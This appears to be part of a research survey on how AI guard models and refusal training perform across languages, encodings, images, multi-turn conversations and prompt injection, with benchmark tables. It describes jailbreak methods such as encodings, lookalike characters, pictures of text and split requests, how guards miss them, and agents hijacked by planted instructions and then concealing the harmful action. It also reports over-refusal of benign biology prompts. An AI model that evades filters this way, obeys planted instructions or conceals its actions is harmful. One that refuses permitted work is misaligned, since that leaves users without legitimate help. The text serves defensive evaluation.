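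English was not always the safest language in this exercise. On privacy, the best-scoring other language was about 8% ahead of English for one model and 14% ahead for the other. Acceptable replies had to be relevant as well as safe, so some of the shortfall in other languages may reflect poor writing. The annotators found more gibberish and invented content in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili.

The evidence on low-resource languages is less reassuring. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared models' refusals of the same prompts in English and ten African languages. According to an existing refusal detector, the models refused more unsafe prompts in English and few in most of the African languages, with Amharic and Swahili as partial exceptions. Some of this apparent gap comes from the detector, since AfriGuard's own detector found more refusals in the African languages, perhaps because it could process longer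 texts without cutting them off.

Vij and colleagues note that replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid a direct "no", which would seem rude. A detector that searches for stock refusal phrases, like the one Mishra and colleagues used in English, would probably undercount refusals in these languages.

Refusals of harmless requests have become rare even in some low-resource languages. *HealMed* (2026) asked four commercial models open-ended medical questions in nine languages, and counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained no substantive information. GPT-4o, from 2024, refused 2% of questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, but none in English. Across all nine languages, the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

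### How guard models score outside English

A guard's developers usually state which languages it covers. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, Llama Guard supports eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes a multilingual test set and guards trained on 1.91 million conversations in 17 languages. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compared many guards on PolyGuard's test of model answers. The table gives F1 scores for some of them.

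| Guard model | English | French | Russian | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict mode | 79.3 | 78.7 | 79.6 | 76.5 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict mode | 75.7 | 74.2 | 75.9 | 73.6 | 75.8 |
| NemoGuard 8B (Nvidia) | 76.9 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| WildGuard 7B (AI2) | 74.5 | 71.8 | 71.5 | 68.0 | 44.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 69.7 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
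| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | 66.4 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 49.6 | 46.8 |

The smallest Qwen guard stays within about two points of its English score in all of these languages, while guards more than ten times its size lose 20 or 30 points in Arabic. Multilingual training data seems to matter more than size here. Meta's list of supported languages does not reliably predict Llama Guard 3's results, since the model scored higher in Russian, which is not on the list, than in French, which is. Newer versions do not necessarily hold up better either. Llama Guard 4 lost 11 points in French, while Llama Guard 3 lost fewer than three.

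Gaps also appear between English and nearby European languages. Bassani and Sanchez's GuardBench leaderboard scores 15 guards on more than 30,000 prompts in each of English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. Every guard scored lower in all four other languages than in English. In Italian, the losses ranged from 3 points for Nvidia's Llama Guard Defensive to almost 20 for MD-Judge, which fell from 86.1 to 66.4. Llama Guard 3 8B lost 4 to 6 points in the four languages, although Meta lists them all as supported, and the 1B version lost 8 to 12.

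These F1 scores don't show whether a guard misses more harmful text or flags more harmless text outside English. The distinction matters to an operator because the first error exposes Italian users to harmful answers, while the second blocks their ordinary questions.

The choice of test texts can reverse the pattern. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compares guards on a different mix of languages, and there Llama Guard 3 scored 66.9 in English and 80.0 in Arabic. ShieldGemma 9B's English score was 90.3 in that comparison and 51.3 in the OpenGuardrails comparison. How well a guard's policy matches the test can evidently matter more than the language.

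Translated test data may also overstate how well some guards perform. PL-Guard notes that PolyGuard relies heavily on machine translation, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes both training on translated material and testing on PolyGuard's data. Machine-translated test prompts should resemble what a guard trained on such text has already seen, whereas people writing in their own language use slang and local references that a translated English prompt lacks.

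Some guards have published multilingual results only for tasks other than filtering. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on exam-style questions professionally translated into 14 languages and found that it matched the general-purpose models it came from. OpenAI notes that this test doesn't directly measure how well the model classifies content under a policy.

### Retraining the model

Deng and colleagues proposed automatically generating safety examples in many languages and training the model on them. ChatGPT produced substantially less unsafe content after this training. The later finding that models can represent a request as harmful without refusing it also supports this approach, because it suggests that training mainly needs to teach the model to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful.

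Refusal training can make ordinary answers worse. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) compared Llama models after refusal training on different mixes of languages, and rated the correctness of their answers from 1 to 5. In low-resource languages, the original 8B model averaged 2.67. Its score fell to 1.71 after training on a balanced mix of languages, 1.59 with high-resource languages only and 1.14 with English only. The 70B model started at 4.01 and lost less, but the balanced mix gave its lowest score, 3.31, compared with 3.48 for English only. In high-resource languages, English-only training did not lower either model's average score.

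A developer can't assume that adding languages to the safety data will protect answer quality in those languages. The best mix appears to depend on the model, and the users who most need better refusals may also lose the most useful answers.

### Using a multilingual guard

A multilingual guard avoids this problem because training it doesn't change the model it guards. Its developers need labelled text in every language, which is why they rely on machine translation. Qwen3Guard's results suggest that training on translated text can work well, at least on translated tests.

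It's harder to teach a guard local context. The AI judge in the exercise by Vij and colleagues did much the same job as an output filter, and it disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Its most common error was to pass a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. It also made errors that would cause false positives in a filter. In Cantonese, for example, it failed to recognise that some personal information was deliberately public.

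The judge also had difficulty recognising malicious intent in prompts that used several languages. The models mixed languages in their replies in every language tested except English and French, and in Malay and Cantonese they drifted into similar languages. An output filter may therefore receive mixed text even if the user wrote in only one language. GuardBench and OpenGuardrails score each language separately, so their results are weak evidence of how often a guard would wrongly flag mixed text.

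### Translating before filtering

An operator can instead translate each message into English and give the translation to an English-language guard. With a perfect translator, this could raise the guard's score by at most the difference between its scores in English and in the original language. In the OpenGuardrails figures, that difference is 30 points for WildGuard in Arabic but less than one point for Qwen3Guard 4B.

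AfriGuard offers the closest evidence that translation into English helps, since the models refused more unsafe prompts in English than in the African languages. But that experiment measured trained-in refusals, and a separate guard might not benefit as much from translation.

Translation also introduces errors. The Canadian team in the joint exercise had to heavily correct machine translations into Cantonese because the software kept confusing it with Mandarin. A tool with this weakness may also make mistakes when translating from Cantonese. A literal translation can turn a harmless idiom into an apparent threat, or remove the connotation that made a euphemism recognisable. When a message switches languages mid-sentence, the software also has to identify which parts to translate.

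Translating messages before filtering them adds delay and computation for every message that needs it. Replies are harder to handle than requests because a translator often needs a whole sentence to get the word order right, while a streaming filter is designed to check each token as it arrives.

If a multilingual guard covers the users' languages well, translating requests brings little benefit and can introduce mistakes. Translation makes more sense for languages that no good guard covers, but these tend to be languages with little training text, for which machine translation is also likely to be poor.

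## Encoded requests and requests sent as images: counting which layer refused

A filter may be unable to read an encoded request. A text-only filter can't read a request sent as an image, though the model behind the filter may still refuse it. Published tests usually report only the total number of refusals, so readers can't tell how much the filter contributed.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) count each layer's refusals separately. The guard share is the fraction of a system's refusals that the external filter produced. For one guard model, the share ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on which text reached the guard.

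### Telling a block from a refusal

When the guard blocks a request, the software returns a fixed refusal message without calling the model, so no request can count as both a block and a model refusal. Zhang and colleagues counted a block only if the reply matched that message exactly, because a looser match would have included some of the model's own refusals. They had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, judge whether each of the other replies was a refusal by the target model. Anyone with saved replies from an earlier test can do the same count without rerunning the test. Outsiders who don't know a product's block message have to infer the source of a refusal from signs such as timing and wording.

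The main comparison put WildGuard, a text-only guard, in front of two small open models that accept images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Open models suited this comparison better because a hosted model may have its own filter. In another part of the study, Anthropic's service returned empty replies to 82% to 93% of one kind of encoded request to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the scoring software counted the empty replies as refusals.

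Each condition used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, in one of three settings:

- The request was a picture of plainly written text, and WildGuard saw only a neutral placeholder.
- The request was encoded text, either a programming task or formal logic, and WildGuard read it as sent.
- The model received the same encoded text, but the evaluator gave WildGuard the original request from the benchmark.

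The last two columns show attack success in percent.

| What WildGuard read | Target model and encoding | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard share | Attack success with guard | Attack success without guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | InternVL3, picture | 0 | 91 | 0% | 7 | 8 |
| Placeholder | Pixtral, picture | 0 | 36 | 0% | 59 | 60 |
| Encoded text | InternVL3, programming | 28 | 34 | 45% | 48 | 57 |
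| Encoded text | InternVL3, logic | 30 | 44 | 41% | 25 | 39 |
| Encoded text | Pixtral, programming | 28 | 35 | 44% | 44 | 60 |
| Encoded text | Pixtral, logic | 30 | 43 | 41% | 31 | 51 |
| Original request | Both models, both encodings | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 1 | 39–60 |

When WildGuard checked what an attacker would actually send, it accounted for fewer than half of the refusals. Repeating the encoded-text runs gave nearly the same result, with 28 to 30 WildGuard blocks and 33 to 45 model refusals.

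The guard share measures which layer refused, not how much harm the guard prevented. In the picture setting, the guard share was 0% on both models, but the attack success rate was 7% on one and 59% on the other. WildGuard blocked 28 of the programming requests to InternVL3, but attack success fell by only 9 points, so most of the blocked requests would probably have failed anyway. Counts like these can also help test whether the two layers miss the same inputs.

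Some of the model refusals were also incomplete. Of InternVL3's 34 refusals of programming requests, 13 came with content that a second judge rated harmful. Without such replies, the guard's share of refusals rises to 57% for programming requests on both models, and is 43% and 45% for logic requests. Whether the guard produced a minority of the refusals therefore depends partly on whether a reply that declines and then helps counts as a refusal.

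### Refusing the encoding instead of the harm

A model may also refuse an encoded request because of its format, without recognising the harm. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, tested this in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They sent four small open models harmful requests and harmless ones on matching topics, first in plain text and then with lookalike characters. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

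| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Lookalike: harmful | Lookalike: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

A test with only harmful requests would rate all four models as about equally safe under this encoding. Llama refused 99% of both harmful and harmless requests, so its refusals did not indicate whether a request was harmful.

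Part of this effect came from the instructions around the text, which described it as encoded. When the researchers put those instructions around plain text, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests, while Qwen refused only 12%. Refusals also varied with the kind of encoding. When the requests were written in letters from a different character set, Llama refused 59% of the harmful ones and 41% of the harmless ones.

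The guard-share study included no harmless encoded requests, so some of the 34 to 44 model refusals and some of WildGuard's 28 to 30 blocks may be responses to the encoding rather than to the harmful content.

### When the evaluator gives the filter the decoded request

WildGuard's 98 blocks came from a test that gave it the original requests from the benchmark's files. This cannot happen in deployment, because an attacker sends only the encoded version.

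An evaluator can still create this setting by accident. Test software uses the original request to judge the answer, so it often stores it next to the disguised version. If a filter's code reads the wrong field, the test runs normally and the attack success rate drops. WildGuard appeared to cut attack success by 38 to 59 points when it checked the original request, but the cut was 9 to 20 points when it checked the text an attacker would send. The mistake would therefore exaggerate the filter's benefit by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 6.

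It is unclear how common the mistake is. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark for image attacks stores the two texts side by side without marking which is which. They also read the code of four other test projects, but found no published number that the mistake had inflated. The mistake did occur in the group's own earlier software, which had shown the unencoded request to two defences used for comparison (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Blind, Not Weak*). Correcting it changed attack success rates against those defences by between −4 and +7 points, far less than the effect on WildGuard.

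The size of the error depends on how a defence uses the text. The ECSO defence asks the model to check its answer and, if the answer seems harmful, to write a new one from a description of the attached image. ECSO does nothing without an image, so the researchers attached an unrelated picture. With the original request in ECSO's internal prompts, attack success on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite seemed to fall from 68% to 5%. With the encoded text, it fell by 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

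In tests on InternVL3 and Pixtral, giving the original request to the step that writes the new answer lowered attack success on programming requests by 18 and 26 points. Giving it to the step that checks for harm made no significant difference, although Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the apparent benefit would come from that step. When writing the new answer, the model was responding to an undisguised request, so ECSO had not become better at detecting the attack.

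SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases the input several times and chooses among the answers by majority vote, showed no such inflation. It cut attack success on programming requests to InternVL3 from 57% to 2% or 3% in either setting. It was much weaker on logic requests, where attack success stayed at 30% or more.

### When the filter has to do the decoding

A deployer can legitimately decode a request if the software works only from the text it received. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small classifier tested on 100 harmful requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as ordinary characters. The classifier flagged all of them when the software decoded them first, but only 7% without decoding. This approach works well for common encodings that software can recognise and reverse, but each new encoding needs its own decoder.

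A language model can try to decode a wider range of disguises, but it may lose the evidence of harm as it does so. In *Blind, Not Weak*, guards blocked 97% of plain harmful requests and 43% of the same requests wrapped in program code. After a model restated the wrapped requests in plain language, the guards blocked only 18% to 27%. Real decoding therefore led to far fewer blocks than the 98 that WildGuard made when it had the original text. Llama Guard 3 was an exception. It still blocked 94% of the harmful requests in code form, but it also flagged 61% of harmless requests in that form, compared with 10% in plain text.

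A guard that lets an encoded harmful request through may have failed to extract its meaning, or may have extracted the meaning and still returned the wrong verdict. More training on labelled examples should help mainly in the second case. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two cases by testing Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 19 encodings. On genuine ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests. The researchers then trained a probe to detect harm in the guards' activations on plain text, and applied it to their activations on the encoded requests.

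For text with invisible characters inserted, the probe detected harm in 8 of 100 requests that Llama Guard 3 passed, and in 7 that WildGuard passed. The method gave no reliable answer for the ciphers. An early analysis had suggested that Llama Guard 3 detected harm in 77% of the requests in one cipher while blocking none of them. But the model Meta built the guard from couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the probe was probably responding to surface features of the text.

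Developers can discourage a guard from treating every encoded message as harmful. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) includes both harmful and harmless requests altered with the same encodings and other mechanical changes. More than 210,000 of its source records are altered this way. Training on both should reduce false positives, but it may not enable a small guard to read a difficult cipher.

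Filtering the replies can also help, because a model that decodes a request may reply in plain language. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on both requests and replies. When Llama 3.1 8B was sent requests hidden in encrypted code, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 5% of the requests and 24% of the replies. Llama Guard flagged 56% of the requests and 61% of the replies, and 20% of the attempts passed both of its checks. Only 38% of the attempts obtained a harmful reply, so a perfectly accurate filter would have flagged 38% of the replies. In the guard-share study, WildGuard checked only the requests, and adding a filter on the replies would probably have raised the external filters' share of the refusals.

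### The same words as text and as a picture

To isolate the effect of images, Zhang and colleagues sent unencoded harmful requests both as text and as pictures of the same words. They compared two text-only guards, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 8B, with GuardReasoner-VL 7B, a multimodal guard, which accepts images as well as text. The table shows blocks per 100 requests and attack success in percent.

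| Guard | Blocks: text | Blocks: picture | InternVL3 attack success: text | InternVL3 attack success: picture | Pixtral attack success: text | Pixtral attack success: picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5 | 8 | 45 | 60 |
| WildGuard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 59 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 81 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 61 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 99 | 98–99 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both text-only guards went from blocking most or all of the requests to blocking none when the requests were sent as images, although people could still read the words. On Pixtral, the text-only guards no longer gave any protection, while the multimodal guard reduced attack success from 60% to 2%.

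On InternVL3, total refusals are almost the same with either guard. When requests were sent as images, the system refused 91 of 100 with WildGuard and all 100 with GuardReasoner-VL, but WildGuard produced none of those refusals and GuardReasoner-VL produced 99. A company that tested WildGuard with InternVL3 might conclude that its system handled images well, then switch to Pixtral and find that most of the harmful requests succeed.

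The refusal counts are less stable than the attack success rates. InternVL3 refused 75 of the requests sent as images when it had no guard and 91 when a text-only guard let all of them through, but the attack success rate hardly changed.

The target models are also small and fairly old (Pixtral dates from 2024 and InternVL3 from 2025). Larger current models may refuse more of these requests on their own, so the 60% figure may not be typical. But the text-only guards' block counts don't depend on the target model, and they were identical with a third model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

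### A blind filter and an inaccurate one

A block rate of zero on harmful pictures could mean that a guard classifies pictures poorly, or that the pictures never reach it. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with two sets of harmless requests. One set contained prompts chosen because they tend to trigger false refusals, and the other contained ordinary prompts. The table gives the number blocked out of 100.

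| Guard | Format | Harmful | Harmless but alarming | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Picture | 99 | 81 | 11 |

The text-only guards gave the same verdict on all 300 pictures, from plainly harmful to completely ordinary, whereas an inaccurate filter's errors would vary with the input. The verdicts were identical because the test software removes the picture before calling either guard. An outside tester of a closed product would see the same zeros but couldn't inspect the software, and so couldn't rule out a filter that receives pictures and always passes them.

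Lowering the threshold can help when a filter is inaccurate. But a text-only guard gives the same score to every picture with the same accompanying text, so any threshold would block either all of them or none. The operator first has to give the guard access to the pictures' content.

GuardReasoner-VL does not block every picture, since it passed 89 of the 100 ordinary harmless requests. But it blocked 81 of the 100 harmless requests that sounded alarming, so using it to screen images would hinder users who often ask harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

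Other multimodal guards do less well. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes Meta's newer Llama Guard 4 as accepting both text and images, but *ProGuard* (2025) found that Llama Guard models did notably worse on images, with or without text, than on text alone. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.0025 out of 1 for Llama Guard 3 Vision on pictures of weapons. That guard does receive the pictures, but its policy may not treat a picture of a weapon as unsafe.

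Guards can also return an "unsafe" verdict without any evidence. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the content of test inputs with blank images, silent audio and similar fillers. Existing multimodal guards still flagged a substantial number of these inputs as unsafe.

### Transcribing images for a text-only guard

An operator can keep a text-only guard and have another model transcribe each image. In *Blind, Not Weak*, transcription raised the block rate on harmful requests in images by 69 to 84 percentage points for four text-only guards. For GuardReasoner-VL, which already accepted images as input, it raised the rate by 17 points.

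With transcription, Llama Guard 3 blocked 9 points more of the harmless requests, while WildGuard blocked 69 points more and Qwen3Guard 70. These requests came from the hardest part of OR-Bench, so the increase on ordinary traffic should be smaller.

The study also counted refusals of harmless requests by layer, using a system that both transcribed and decoded its inputs. As the guards blocked more harmless requests, the models refused fewer, because fewer reached them, so the total rose by less than the guards' blocks did. With WildGuard in front of the model Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the total rose from 48% to 62%.

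Even with transcription, an attacker can use other disguises. The study used eleven, some in text and some in images, and counted a harmful request as successful if any of them obtained a harmful answer. With no guard, 89% of the harmful requests succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL. The lowest success rate in the main comparison was 43%, from a system in which WildGuard checked both the transcribed and the decoded text. That system refused 83% of the harmless requests, compared with 26% for the model alone.

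## Indirect requests: when the harm is not in the wording

An indirect request may contain no harmful question, whereas an encoded request still contains one that software can find by decoding the text. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist can ask about a pathogen in the same words. A user can divide a harmful project into ordinary-looking steps and ask about them one at a time. An attacker can also leave instructions on a web page for someone else's AI system to read, in which case the user's own request is innocent.

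A safeguard can detect the harm in the pathogen question only if it has information about who is asking, which the text rarely includes. It needs the earlier messages to detect the harm in the divided project, and it needs to compare the web page with the user's request to detect the planted instructions.

### Dual-use requests and safe completions

A dual-use request could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and neither the model nor a filter can verify which one the user intends. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether 14 models give more useful answers once a user explains a harmless purpose. But a dishonest user can give the same explanation. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, persuasive framing lowered the median refusal rate to 5%.

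However, both layers can examine the answer, and much of the danger depends on how detailed it is. An exchange classifier can block an answer that is too detailed, while OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, teaches the model to write a less detailed one.

Yuan and colleagues describe a change in policy as well as training. Under OpenAI's earlier rules on illicit behaviour, the model refused any request that sought advice for wrongdoing or came too close to it. Under the new rules, the test is whether the model's reply would make harm materially easier. For example, the model may describe common car-theft methods in general terms but may not give usable instructions. If a user openly says they want to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

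The fine-tuning examples show the model three kinds of reply: a full answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward described earlier, helpfulness multiplied by safety, and gives borderline or minor violations an intermediate safety score. Suppose a detailed reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while a general one scores 0.5 and 1. Their rewards are 0.27 and 0.5, so training favours the general reply. The model doesn't have to decide whether the user is honest.

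OpenAI compared two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. A reasoning model graded four replies from each version to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer than the refusal-trained one on dual-use prompts and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness, on a four-point scale, than the refusal-trained version's safe replies.

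OpenAI also had people who were not shown its policy compare the two versions' replies to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained ones. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained reply 30%.

The gains were larger between two released models, the refusal-trained o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 points safer on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Its failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the new safety training may explain only part of the improvement.

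The evidence that safe-completion training makes models more useful is stronger than the evidence that it makes them safer. In the controlled comparison, it did not improve safety on the biology prompts, although most high-risk biology questions are dual-use. The safe-completion version was also slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though OpenAI thinks the extra failures were probably minor.

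### RefusalBench and Youden's J

Safe completions make refusal counts harder to interpret. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) counted how often 19 models refused biology requests in May 2026. It used 141 protein-design prompts in 47 matched triples, each of which keeps the task the same and changes only the target protein. Benign prompts use a human protein, borderline prompts use one from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and dual-use prompts use a toxin or a protein from a more tightly controlled organism. Each model received every prompt five times. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

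The study used Youden's J to measure how well a model separates risky requests from safe ones. J is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. A J of 1 means perfect separation, and a J of 0 means the model refuses both kinds equally often. The main analysis treats the dual-use prompts as the harmful ones. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of these and 91.5% of the benign prompts, so its J is 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038. Grok 4.20, from xAI, refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones, for a J of 0.787. Kimi refused about twice as many prompts overall, but its refusals were almost unrelated to risk.

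The table gives refusal rates in percent for seven of the models. The last column covers a separate set of 15 prompts with explicitly harmful aims.

| Model | All 141 prompts | Benign | Dual-use | Youden's J | Explicitly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 0.04 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9 | 76.6 | 100 | 0.23 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0 | 33.3 | 100 | 0.67 | 100 |
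| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 0.30 | 100 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 0.79 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8 | 3.8 | 17.0 | 0.13 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.00 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused more prompts than Opus 4.6 and was worse at distinguishing dual-use prompts from benign ones. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so nearly all the additional refusals were of benign prompts.

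J is meaningful only if a model should refuse the dual-use prompts, which is debatable because they describe legitimate research. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused few of them but almost all of the explicitly harmful prompts, so counting only the latter as harmful raises its J from 0.13 to 0.92. It also partly answered 64.3% of the dual-use prompts. Those replies may be the kind of safe completion that OpenAI recommends, or dangerous answers with a disclaimer. Weidener and colleagues did not grade the content of partial answers, so we can't tell which from their figures.

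### Whether Anthropic's models or its filters refused

The four Anthropic models in the study refused 43.8% of benign prompts and all dual-use prompts. The other companies' models refused 12.9% of benign prompts and 25.2% of dual-use prompts. Weidener and colleagues attribute this difference to Anthropic's API stack (the service through which customers reach the model, including any filters) rather than to the model's weights alone. They point out that 2,218 of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals had the same reason code, "safety policy", which suggests a few standard messages rather than case-by-case reasoning. They also sent 36 of the prompts to five models under four other system prompts (the operator's standing instructions). The table shows the percentage of prompts refused under each.

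| Model | No system prompt | Model described as a careful researcher | User described as an approved researcher | Told to refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.7 |

The two Anthropic models' refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points across the system prompts, while the other models' rates varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Weidener and colleagues argue that a filter in front of the model would produce the stability seen in the Anthropic models.

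Both arguments are weaker than they look. The uniform codes partly reflect a rule in the study's software, which automatically assigned the "safety policy" code to every reply marked as filtered. A model trained to cite its safety policy would also produce uniform codes.

The stability has other explanations too. Both Anthropic models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under every system prompt, so their refusal rates could vary only on the 12 benign prompts. Sonnet 4.6's rate on those ranged from 41.7% to 61.7%, but this 20-point difference shrinks to 6.7 points when averaged over all 36 prompts. Training alone could also make a model refuse the riskier prompts every time. Most of the variation in the other models came from the one system prompt that told them to refuse when in doubt. Without it, the refusal rates of Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro did not vary, which made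 them more stable than the Anthropic models.

Other results in the study support the filter explanation better. In the system-prompt test, the great majority of the Anthropic models' refusals were marked as filtered, as were all of their refusals of the 15 explicitly harmful prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also gave different outcomes in only 6 of 703 matched trials, even though the test setting added randomness to replies. A shared filter would explain this close match, since two separately trained models would probably disagree more often. Anthropic also says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests as a safety margin.

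A filter therefore probably produced most of these refusals. The models might also have refused, but a blocked request gives no evidence of what the model would have done. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison measures the whole service. To separate the model's refusals from the filter's, a tester would have to run the same prompts with the filters off.

### Harm spread over several turns

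When a user builds up to a harmful goal step by step, the evidence is spread across the conversation. The model normally receives the whole conversation, but a filter may not. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) includes pairs of conversations that differ only in the first message, which states a harmful aim in one version but not the other. The later questions sound ordinary, and a filter that checks only the latest message has to give them the same verdict in both versions.

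A model may still fail to use the evidence it has. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) tested three models on harmful goals, posed either in a single request or through a conversation in which a simulated user built on each reply. All three, even those that had seemed robust to single requests, gave much more harmful answers in the conversations.

Training can reduce this weakness. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models on conversations that start harmlessly and escalate. Before additional safety training, reasoning models gave harmful answers 52.5% of the time. Two existing training methods reduced this to 32.5% and 22.5%, and the study's own method reduced it to 15%. In the published example, the retrained model refused when the conversation began to turn towards harm and kept refusing. All four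 rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have been small.

Developers can also improve a model's behaviour without retraining it. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat service, claude.ai, improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations.

Guard models can read whole conversations too, but some do it much better than others. On conversations written by people, *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.997 for Qwen3Guard and 0.695 for Llama Guard 3, where 0.5 is chance. The two models had only 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, respectively, so a guard doesn't need to be large to detect this pattern. However, AUC doesn't show how early a guard flags a conversation, and a flag that comes after the model has answered the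 last step is too late. If the user asks about each step in a separate conversation, neither layer receives the steps together unless the operator links the conversations.

### Instructions hidden in documents and web pages

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or an email account, to carry out a task. Whatever the agent reads enters the same context as the user's request, so an attacker can plant instructions in a web page they control or an email they send. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker may, for example, want the agent to forward private files or insert a flaw into a program.

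The agent should ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task rather than refuse it. Developers can train models to do this, and operators can add a detector that screens each document before the model reads it. The model has an advantage in detecting planted instructions because it receives both the document and the user's request, while many detectors receive only the document.

An ordinary guard model is a poor substitute for a specialised injection detector because planted instructions may not break any content policy. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), Llama Guard 3 1B flagged 43.7% of the malicious texts and 45.9% of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M, built to detect injections, caught 90% of the malicious texts but also flagged 69% of the harmless ones. Manuals and how-to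 guides contain many instructions, and without the user's question the detector couldn't distinguish these from planted ones.

### Trained resistance to hidden instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user didn't reveal it. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to aim for, so they had an easier task than most real attackers.

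Newer models resist such attacks better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results on an external benchmark of attacks from a red-teaming competition. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

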